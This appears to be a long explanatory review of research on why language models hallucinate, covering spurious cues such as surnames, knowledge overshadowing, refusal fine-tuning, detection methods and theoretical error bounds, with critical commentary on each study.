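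### Known people and strangers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether detectors could still recognise hallucinations. One detector used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words of its own answer. Others measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, or used patterns in its attention heads, and the last was a linear probe on its internal activations. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but the AUROC of most had dropped sharply by ρ = 0.9. The detectors declined similarly on SmolLM2.

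The labels in this test record whether the model had seen a person in training, not whether its answer was true. For the "factual" half, the researchers asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the pretraining data. For the "hallucinated" half, they changed those people's middle names or, with SmolLM2, used random people the model had never seen. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, might become Gracie Anne Howell, who has no birthplace, so every answer about her counts as a hallucination.

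A real stranger has a birthplace, and if real strangers followed the same rule as the people in the dataset, a guess from the surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. A detector of false answers should then treat most of these guesses as true. The drop in AUROC shows that remembered answers become harder to tell from guesses. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model has a record of a person, but it is a different problem from telling true answers from false ones.

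The drop in AUROC was also not inevitable. With 200 possible cities, a well-calibrated model would be about 0.5% confident when guessing an unfamiliar person's city at ρ = 0, and about 90% confident at ρ = 0.9. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector based on confidence would still separate remembered answers from guesses perfectly if the model were at least 95% confident in everything it remembered. The drop means that the model was no more confident in some remembered answers than in some guesses.

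One possible reason is that the models had less to gain from memorising. In the earlier example with 200 places, memorising a birthplace lowers the average loss by only 0.85, instead of 5.30, if the model already uses the surname. Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about confident errors in a simpler kind of model.

### Refusal fine-tuning

Refusal fine-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They matched the names to those of the known people, so that a model couldn't identify the unseen people by unusual surnames. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 known people who were not in the fine-tuning data, and the refusal rate on 5,000 other unknown people.

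Both fell as ρ rose, at every model size from about 100 million to a billion parameters. Training a model to decline questions about some attributes also did not make it decline questions about the rest.

In a more detailed analysis of a mid-sized model, almost all of the fall in accuracy came from unnecessary refusals rather than false statements about people the model had learned about. Refusals count as truthful, so they made the model less useful without increasing its untruthful outputs.

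The researchers report almost no false answers about known people at any strength of the correlation. I think this matters more than the paper suggests. At ρ = 0.9, roughly one known person in ten has an attribute that doesn't match their surname, so if the surname had regularly overridden what the model had memorised, up to a tenth of its answers about known people would have been false. The surname influenced the model's answers when it had no better information, and may have made it less sure of what it did know.

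The lower refusal rate on strangers is better evidence for the paper's argument, since a model that doesn't refuse has to guess. But a stronger correlation also makes the guesses more accurate. As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 questions about strangers at ρ = 0, 600 at ρ = 0.5 and 400 at ρ = 0.9. With 200 possible answers, its 100 guesses at ρ = 0 are nearly all false. At ρ = 0.5 it makes 400 guesses, of which about 199 are false, and at ρ = 0.9 it makes 600, of which about 60 are false. The strongest correlation could therefore lead to the fewest false statements even though it reduces refusals the most, as long as the strangers resemble the people in the training data.

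If they don't, most of the 600 guesses could be false. A test on people sampled with a lower ρ than in the training data would measure this directly.

### The wording of the question as a cue

In a variant of the experiment, the cue was the style of the question. Wang and colleagues chose one attribute, the person's profession, and asked about it in a fixed wording with probability ρ_style. Otherwise, they drew the wording at random from all available templates. This correlation between profession and wording was present only in fine-tuning.

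With no correlation, perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly (AUROC close to 1.0). Its AUROC fell sharply as the correlation became stronger, and most of the other detectors also got worse. Accuracy on known people and refusals for unknown people fell, as they had with surnames.

For the refusal test, the researchers used the fixed wording only in questions about unknown people, so it was a cue for "I don't know" and not for any particular profession. A model that had learned to refuse when it saw this wording might answer a question about a stranger that was worded differently, which would explain the drop in refusals if the wording of the test questions varied. A style cue like this can make a model guess when it should refuse, but unlike a surname, it doesn't determine which answer the model gives.

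### Co-occurrence in trained models

Nobody can set ρ for a model that a company has already trained, so for such models Wang and colleagues used a substitute based on Wikipedia. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model then extracted the names and other entities from the question and the answer, and the researchers measured how much the Wikipedia articles that mention them overlap:

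*J* = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 0 if the two never appear in the same article and 1 if they always appear together. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this similarity. They measured confidence by asking the models to rate their answers from 1 to 5, and consistency by the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one.

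Both averages rose with co-occurrence. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger associations make models more confident even when they are wrong. But the averages include right answers too, so the rise could mean that the models have learned more about things that Wikipedia often mentions together. Supporting the conclusion would require averages over only the wrong answers.

The detection results are better evidence, because the labels in this test do record whether an answer was right. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors got worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. Wang and colleagues couldn't run these detectors on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, because they had access only through an interface that hides the models' internals. The decline in detection is what one would expect if associations produced confident errors, but it could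 also happen if the models were confident about nearly everything in the highest group, which would leave a detector little variation to work with. The researchers also didn't vary co-occurrence themselves, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as subject or difficulty.

The ratio is also a poor substitute for a surname correlation because it is high only if both entities appear in similar numbers of articles. If 50,000 articles mention Moscow and ten mention a certain Petrov, *J* is only 10/50,000, or 0.0002, even if all ten that mention Petrov also mention Moscow. Questions about obscure people whose surnames hint at the answer would therefore mostly end up in the low groups.

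Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked, "To which academic society was computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve elected in 2020?" The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. They suggest that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the association instead of the fact about Adve, which it had very probably seen in training.

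That is plausible, and the answer is a false statement about a real person. But Adve's name is also more closely associated with the wrong answer (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so the model might have given the same answer because texts about Adve often mention the association. An invariance test could separate the two explanations by removing "computer scientist" from the question. If the model then stopped giving the wrong answer, the phrase would be the likely cause.

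### Knowledge overshadowing

In the surname experiment, the models had no facts about the strangers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied false answers to questions whose right answers were in the training data. In knowledge overshadowing, a question contains two conditions and the model answers as if it contained only one. If the conditions are *A* and *B*, and *A* overshadows *B*, then

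*p*(answer | *A*, *B*) ≈ *p*(answer | *A*)

Researchers asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. "AI scientists" had overshadowed "female" in the prompt. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma, the model's training corpus, and none of female ones. They presumably missed some mentions of women, because OLMo's list also included Fei-Fei Li.

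To test whether such an imbalance causes the errors, they fine-tuned five models on invented facts in which one answer was between 10 and 100 times as common as another. The later paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with a ratio of five to one. Six questions begin with "Where was this event location?" and then describe an event. The answer is "Dubai" for five of them and "Istanbul" for the sixth. The descriptions don't indicate the location (one of the Dubai events is a move to Paris), so a model can get the sixth question right only by memorising it.

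The spurious feature here is the wording that all six questions share. The researchers measured how often the models gave the common answer to the rare question, and divided this by how often the models correctly gave that answer to the common questions. The table shows this ratio as a percentage for questions about locations.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
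| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.8 | 40.2 | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2-2.8B | 32.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

The rate rose with the imbalance for every model. It also rose in the other tasks, which concerned dates, gender and negation. In the negation task, Mistral-7B's rate reached 88.3% at an imbalance of 100:1. The model tended to give the same name when asked who was a renowned physicist and when asked who was not.

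These answers contradict the training data, even though the models were trained on the same questions in 40 passes through it. This experiment is therefore a better test than the surname experiment of whether a cue can displace a fact. But the models may never have learned the rare fact, in which case the common answer was just their best guess.

### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a formula to predict the rate. They trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), with imbalances from 2:1 to 100:1. They also varied the length of the shared wording. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" distinguishes the question. It counts as one token and the other words count as six, so the relative length *L* is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. In their example of the error, a model completes this prompt with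 "Kim Jong Un".

They found that the rate *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the imbalance *P*, of the length *L* and of the model's size *S*:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c), *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*c), *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*c)

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Each time the imbalance doubles, the rate should rise by the same number of points.

The 2024 figures for locations allow a rough check of the law. On a logarithmic scale of ratios, a straight line through Llama-2's rates at 10:1 and 100:1 predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, very close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%. A line drawn the same way for GPT-J predicts 47.6% and 61.8%, above the measured 40.2% and 52.4%. The law can't hold at extreme ratios, because the logarithm has no upper limit and the rate of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

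Zhang and colleagues used the curves from random tokens to predict the rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. For a true rate of 50%, the prediction would typically miss by about four points. That is close, given how little random tokens resemble sentences, but the sentences also had a planted imbalance of known size. The researchers say that measuring how common a piece of knowledge is in real text remains an open problem, so nobody can yet put the right value of *P* into the formula for a commercial model.

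They could, however, vary the length of a prompt. When a short prompt said that the cat in Schrödinger's box was already dead when it was put in, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that it would be alive when the box was opened. When a longer prompt described the box and its contents in more detail, GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the familiar version of the thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. In this single example, the model failed to account for a condition in a long prompt that it had handled correctly in a short one.

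### Amplifying the neglected word

The remedy in the 2025 paper, called CoDA, needs no further training. It removes words from the prompt one at a time and checks how much the model's predictions change. If removing a word changes little, the model was probably neglecting it. CoDA then scores each possible next token *y* by

log *p*(*y* | full prompt) − log *p*(*y* | prompt without the neglected word)

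For example, Qwen's chat model answered "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 30% with the word "African" and 40% without it, and an African researcher has 5% with the word and 0.5% without it. Each answer's score is the log of the ratio between its two probabilities. Bengio gets ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 and the African researcher gets ln(0.05/0.005) = 2.30, so the African researcher scores higher despite being the less likely answer.

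On the random-token test, CoDA raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. It raised Llama-2's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on MemoTrap, where a model must end a proverb with an unusual word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on NQ-Swap, where a passage contradicts what the model has memorised. These are large gains over the ordinary method of always choosing the most likely token, but the models were still wrong more than half the time. An earlier version of the method in the 2024 paper reduced hallucination rates by 11.2% to 39.4% in relative terms. At the low end, Llama-2-13B's rate on questions about celebrities fell from 86.1% to 76.4%.

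CoDA can only amplify information in the prompt. If someone asks where Petrov was born, the prompt contains his surname but not his birthplace, so it has no neglected word that would point to Toronto.

### Which cue a model adopts

All these experiments plant one cue, but real text contains many. Researchers have tested which of two cues a classifier adopts when both fit the training data perfectly. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish texts containing computer code from English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English texts containing code, and it sorted them by language.

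They repeated this with 37 features in 1,326 combinations, and found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength. The difference between two features' strengths predicts how strongly the classifier will favour one over the other. For pairs left out when computing the strengths, it correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favour 92.4% of the time.

The presence of false claims was among the weakest features, along with harmfulness and sycophancy. A classifier trained to recognise falsehoods may therefore learn some other feature that the false examples in its training data happen to share, such as their language or tone. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned models rely on it more, but had little effect on probes. These results are preliminary. AI tools did much of the coding, and the researchers think it more likely than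 not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

A cue can also be very small. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) fine-tuned a model on film reviews after inserting a single date into every training review of one class. He used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. When he added the same date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had the date in training. A model trained without the dates assigned 14,003 to that class. One meaningless token could thus override a review's content, although the result was only a wrong label.

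### Larger models

The results conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues describe hallucinations from spurious correlations as "immune to model scaling", but the largest model they trained from scratch had about a billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to overshadowing. But in the 2024 paper's test with random tokens, the average rate for the Pythia family was 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million parameters), between 78.4% and 78.7% for the next three, and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest.

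Mateos Salles found the reverse in a test with many more inserted tokens. He compared accuracy on film reviews with and without the tokens. With the smallest LoRA setting, the gap was 20.1 points for a model with 22 million parameters and 0.95 points for Llama-3-8B. This may be partly because Llama-3-8B could already classify most reviews correctly, so the tokens could add little to its accuracy.

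Invented biographies differ from real ones in a similar way. Wang and colleagues' models were trained on 50 texts about each known person, all from the same set of templates, and the surname was the only deliberate clue to an unknown person's attributes. A large model may have been trained on thousands of texts about a famous person and a single sentence about an obscure one, along with first names, schools and employers that support or contradict the surname. The weight it gives each clue can't be calculated from ρ. One could learn more by fine-tuning a large model on invented biographies with a planted surname correlation, then asking it about real people with those surnames whose birthplaces it gave correctly before fine-tuning.

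## Theories of why models learn the cue and err with confidence

The experiments with planted correlations show that a model will answer from a surname when it has no better evidence, but they don't explain why models learn to rely on the surname so readily or why the resulting errors are confident. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, is part of the explanation. It makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss on the current examples.

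### Why a shared feature comes first

Suppose a tiny model classifies nine people called Petrov as coming from either Russia or Canada, and all nine come from Russia. Each person has two features, a surname that all nine share and a full name that nobody else has. The model has one weight per feature, starting at zero, and adds a person's two weights to get a score *m*. It gives "Russia" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is 50% at the start.

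For each example, gradient descent raises both of the person's weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Each pass through the data raises the surname's weight nine times and each full name's weight once, so the surname's weight stays about nine times as large. When the model reaches 99% confidence, the score is about 4.6, of which the surname contributes 4.14 and the full name 0.46.

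The model is now 98% confident that a tenth Petrov, whom it has never seen, comes from Russia, because the surname alone gives him a score of 4.14. It has learned very little about the nine individuals, and would be only 61% confident about each of them without the surname. More training on the same people hardly helps, because 1 − *p* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each update is a fiftieth of its original size. A feature that the model learns early removes the error that would have driven it to learn the others. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

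Shah and colleagues (2020) describe a related tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A network can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore more complex features that predict it just as well. In the paper, "simple" refers to the shape of the rule that separates the classes. The surname in the Petrov example is simple only in that one weight covers many people.

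Suppose the training data also includes a Petrov from Toronto. When the model is about 90% confident in "Russia" for everyone, the nine Russian Petrovs each push the surname's weight up by 0.1 and the one from Toronto pushes it down by 0.9, so the weight stops growing. But the weight for his full name still gets a push of 0.9, nine times as strong as anyone else's. The model therefore learns the pattern first and the exception later, if training lasts long enough. This fits the experiments of Wang and colleagues, whose models relied on the surname for people they had not learned about but made almost no false statements about people they had.

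### The kernel theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is guessing. The theorem concerns kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, usually giving more weight to those nearby. Each question is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. In one correlated region 99% of the labels are +1, and in another 99% are −1. These two regions represent people whose surnames predict their birthplaces. In the rest of the sphere, the noisy region, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a model can only learn it by memorising it.

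The best prediction for an unseen point is the average label around it. This average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 in the positive region, −0.98 in the negative region and 0 in the noisy region. The detector uses the absolute value of the prediction as the model's confidence, and flags an answer as a hallucination if that confidence is below a threshold τ.

How well this works depends on how the model balances memorising against generalising. If a penalty keeps its predictions smooth, they approach the averages as the data grow. The model then makes confident predictions for unseen examples in the correlated regions and uncertain ones for everything in the noisy region, including its training examples. If the kernel is so narrow that each training point affects only the prediction at that point, the model memorises every label and predicts zero everywhere else. This makes detection trivial,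 but the model has learned nothing that applies to new cases.

The main theorem covers a model that reproduces every training label exactly, including the exceptions, and still predicts well on new points, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Under some technical assumptions, its confidence on almost all unseen points in the correlated regions approaches 0.98 as the training set grows, so with enough training data it passes any threshold below 0.98. This happens because a model that generalises must come close to the best possible prediction, which is a confident one in a correlated region.

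As in their experiments, "hallucination" here means an answer about an unseen case, and 99% of the confident answers about such cases in the correlated regions would be right. The theorem excludes only thresholds below 0.98. The model's confidence is exactly 1 on its training examples and close to 0.98 on unseen ones, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would separate most of them. In practice, however, such a narrow margin can easily disappear. When Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on data of this kind, the detector's AUROC fell as the correlated regions grew.

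Kernel regression is very different from a language model. Wang and colleagues connect the two using earlier results showing that extremely wide networks, including transformers (the architecture behind most language models), behave like kernel regression under certain kinds of training. But in that limit the kernel stays fixed, so the network never learns a new way to represent its input. Real language models have finite width and do learn representations. They also choose among many thousands of tokens instead of two labels, minimise a different loss, and can output "I don't know".

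I think the theorem shows that a model can be confident about people it has not learned about without any defect in training. It does not explain false statements about people the model has learned about, since a model that reproduces every training label makes no such errors.

### Frequent associations against the prompt

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to explain errors of this other kind, where the model has the relevant information but still answers wrongly. In one of their examples, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is wrong because the car would stay at home.

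In their theory, a prompt activates keys, which are salient features such as "50 meters" or "car wash". Each key brings up a task, meaning roughly what to do with the key or which relation to retrieve. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *z* is a weighted sum over all pairs of a key *k* and a task *t*:

*P*(*y* | *z*) = Σ *P*(*k*, *t* | *z*) × *P*(*y* | *z*; *k*, *t*)

The first factor is the weight the model gives to a pair, and the second is how likely the answer would be if that pair were the right one to use. The theory is about what happens when two pairs compete. At the car wash, the shortcut pair links a short distance to walking, and the correct pair links a car wash to bringing a car. If π is how often a pair occurs in the pretraining data, Hu and colleagues derive approximately

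*P*(shortcut answer | *z*) / *P*(right answer | *z*) ≳ [π(shortcut pair) / π(correct pair)] × *c*

where *c* compares how confidently each pair leads to its own answer, and they assume that it is at least 1. Suppose the pretraining data link short distances to walking 20 times as often as they link car washes to bringing a car. With *c* = 1, the model gives "walk" 20 times the probability of "drive", or about 95% if these are the only answers.

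Hu and colleagues call this key-selection bias, because the model picks the wrong part of the prompt. In task-retrieval bias, the model picks the right part but retrieves the wrong relation. Their example describes a physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The sentence rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because he is so often linked to relativity. BERT made a similar error when it completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

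The derivation comes close to assuming what it sets out to explain. Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, so only their frequencies in the pretraining data matter. But the sentence about relativity is there to shift the balance from Einstein to Fermi. If it has no effect, the model has already ignored the decisive information. The frequency ratio is also above 1 by definition, because Hu and colleagues call a candidate the shortcut only if its pair is more frequent.

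They defend the assumption for keys that rarely appeared together in pretraining, because the model had no chance to learn which one matters. They also prove a version in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any pair by at most a factor *B*. The shortcut still gets more weight if it is more than *B*² times as frequent, which is 25 times for *B* = 5. This version is more informative, but *B* is unknown for any real model. A model that correctly interpreted the sentence about relativity would reduce Einstein's weight to almost nothing, which is possible only if *B* is large.

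### The scientist questions

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues built TRAPQA, which has two parts. For the first, Scientist QA, they selected pairs with very similar careers from 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. In one question, the description fits both Albert Einstein and the theoretical physicist Edward Witten, and the added fact is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the right answer is Witten.

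There were 2,925 questions. In the main test, each model saw the description and the two names and had to recall the rest without web search. In a second test, the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles.

Hu and colleagues also asked each model two yes-or-no questions, in separate conversations, to find out whether it had the necessary facts. For this pair, the probes were whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If a model answers a probe wrongly, it may have chosen the wrong scientist because it lacked the fact. If it answers both correctly and still chooses Einstein, it apparently had the facts and failed to use them. (These probes are ordinary questions, unlike the classifiers that read a model's internal activations.)

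| Model and reasoning effort | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors when both probes were right | Share of all errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
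| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

A model guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so DeepSeek without reasoning did not do much better than chance. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions, and Hu and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other models.

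They conclude that many errors come from facts the models had but did not use. The last column seems to support this, but a yes-or-no question is easy to answer correctly by luck. If a model has learned one of the two facts and guesses the other, it will guess right about half the time, so about as many of these cases should have both probes right as only one. GPT-5.2 at high effort made 159 errors on questions with both probes right and 133 on questions with one right, so lucky guesses could account for most of the 159. For Gemini at low effort the numbers were 57 and 16, so luck explains much less. Some failures to use a known fact are probably real, but the table overstates how common they are. Asking each probe several times in different wordings would reduce the problem.

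The near-perfect scores with profiles show that the models could compare two people when given the facts. They also show that a prompt can greatly shift the balance between the candidates, contrary to the theorem's main assumption.

It is also unclear whether frequency caused the errors. Hu and colleagues scored scientists' fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and found that models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favored famous names. GPT-5.2 at high effort was wrong on 8.20% of these questions and 13.52% of the others, and the pattern was the same in all eight settings. The researchers infer that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as one between a scientist and an award. That is possible, but they didn't measure such associations, and a simpler explanation is that models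 have learned more about famous people.

One result fits their theory better. When a model got one probe right and one wrong, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right one. GPT-5.2 at high effort had an error rate of 46.03% in the first case and 31.78% in the second. Ruling out a tempting candidate seems to matter more than confirming the right one.

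Ten questions got wrong answers in all eight settings, including one about an award that distinguishes the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models share shortcuts. But a question that every model gets wrong may also have a wrong reference answer.

The models' stated confidence tracked correctness in some cases but not in others. DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 84.9 out of 100 both when it was right and when it was wrong. Gemini at low effort averaged 97.4 when right and 76.2 when wrong.

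### The everyday questions

The other part of TRAPQA has 500 questions like the one about the car wash. Hu and colleagues used GPT to turn word associations from a database of human responses into short scenarios with two options, one tempting and one that works. In one scenario, an employee has paid a toll by mistake. Payroll only scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. The employee should give payroll a copy, but a model chose the original.

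At least one model failed on 211 of the 500 questions. Gemini made 18 errors, GPT-5.2 made 44, Claude made 81 and DeepSeek without reasoning made 182. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for these errors, because the prompt contains the decisive information and the rest is common sense.

The error counts don't show that the tempting cue caused the errors, though. To test this in the car wash example, one could change the distance from 50 metres to 5 kilometres. If the model then recommends driving, it was following the distance. If it still recommends walking, something else went wrong. The errors are also bad advice about imaginary situations, so they are only indirect evidence about false statements.

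Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural. They note that they could not observe the weights in their model, measure the pretraining frequencies or show that frequency was the only cause of any error.

### Facts without a pattern

Other theories predict that models will confidently state falsehoods even without any spurious feature. Kalai and colleagues observe that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this classifier often mistakes false statements for true ones, the model must also generate falsehoods. Apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements.

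For some facts, no classifier can do well. A person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and nothing else about the person indicates which is right. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays in a text appear only once, there are probably many others that the text never mentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has just finished pretraining should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

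The full bound is weaker for small datasets:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For *s* = 0.2 and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is about 7.7% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated and its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model could reduce its loss by correcting the miscalibration.

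The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other, which excludes spurious features. Birthplaces violate this assumption because surnames partly predict them. Such a cue reduces the number of false guesses but makes the model far more confident in those that remain. Without such a cue, a calibrated model guessing a birthday would be less than 1% confident in any date.

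This theory alone would therefore predict hesitant errors, at least until later training changes how the model answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", which was true of nine of the ten they examined. Developers who optimise for such scores teach their models to guess. Grading can explain why a model guesses "Russia" instead of saying "I don't know", but not why it chooses Russia over another country, such as Peru.

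### Confident errors from limited memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that random facts can produce confident errors too. To remove the problem of unseen facts, they assume that every true fact was in the training data and that the model only has to reject everything else. They also assume perfect training and error-free data, leaving memory as the only limitation.

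Their model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. One might expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts, or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best strategy when the model minimises the usual logarithmic loss and true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones. The best strategy gives every true statement the same high confidence, gives most false ones zero, and gives a fraction *q* of the false ones exactly the same confidence as the true ones. The memory it needs is

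log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact

If each fact were stored as a five-bit code, which has only 32 possible values, about one false statement in 32 would happen to match the stored code. With 5 bits per person, about 11 of the 364 wrong birthdays would look as true as the right one. With 10 bits, an average of about 0.4 wrong birthdays would. Some computer programs use a similar method, called a Bloom filter, to check whether an item is on a list. It never misses an item on the list but occasionally accepts one that isn't.

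No confidence threshold can remove these errors, because the model assigns the accepted falsehoods the same confidence as the facts. A detector's failure therefore does not prove that a spurious feature caused an error, since limited memory might also be the cause.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers that had to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most strings outside the list scored near zero, but some scored as high as those on the list. The models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and separately on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It stored 14% to 22% more information than the minimum.

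These models judged statements supplied to them, whereas a chatbot has to produce its own and may never produce most of the falsehoods it would accept. Guo and Li argue that even models with billions of parameters can run out of memory for birthdays, because random facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge. Structured knowledge reduces the loss more, so it takes priority in training. The surname pattern would presumably benefit in the same way, since one rule improves the predictions for thousands of people. Limited memory could then favour the cue over the individual records, much as gradient starvation does.

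### Telling the theories apart

The theories predict different false answers, which the table compares.

| Theory | When errors occur | Which false answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features and the kernel theorem | The case is new and breaks the pattern | The one the cue suggests | High if the correlation is strong |
| Key-task model | The model has the facts, but a frequent association competes with them | The one with the frequent association | High if the imbalance is large |
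| Arbitrary facts | The fact was rare or absent in training | Scattered, and may vary between attempts | Low if the model is calibrated |
| Limited memory | The model has too little room, even for facts it has seen | Scattered, but probably stable between attempts | As high as for true answers |

Asking a model the same question many times would help to separate errors about arbitrary facts from other errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which look like guesses about an arbitrary fact. If a model gives the same false answer every time, changing the cue can show whether it affects the answer. Suppose a model confidently places many obscure people named Petrov in Russia, but places the same people in England when the question calls them Smith. Limited memory alone wouldn't produce such a regular change, because the errors it allows follow no pattern. Wang and colleagues'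 surname experiments already provide evidence of this kind.

The key-task model and the kernel theorem differ on errors about facts that a language model has demonstrably learned. If the language model reliably gives a person's birthplace when asked directly, but in a comparison gives the place usually associated with the person's surname, the key-task model can explain the error and the kernel theorem can't.

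More than one theory can apply to the same false answer. A model may have no record of a particular Petrov because the training data mention him only once. It may guess because its training rewarded guessing, and it may answer "Russia" because of his surname. Researchers could vary these causes separately by training models on invented biographies and changing the number of texts about each person, the reward for "I don't know" and the strength of the surname correlation. Missing knowledge would be the main cause of the errors if more texts about each person removed most of the false answers, while removing the correlation only replaced "Russia" with random places.

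## Evidence from inside the model

Changing a question and comparing the answers gives only indirect evidence of how the model produces them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change its activations while it answers, as Mishra and colleagues did when they disabled attention heads in Qwen. If switching off an internal signal turns a false answer into "I don't know", that signal helped cause the false answer.

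### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute network that imitates part of the model using 30 million internal signals, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a place or a symptom. For a given prompt, they could then trace which signals strengthened or weakened which others. (Interpretability researchers call these signals "features" too, although they are inside the model and not in its input.)

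Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and wrote that it had no definitive record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" signals. The chat format alone activates these signals, so the model declines by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens the signals. If the question is about Michael Jordan, signals for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

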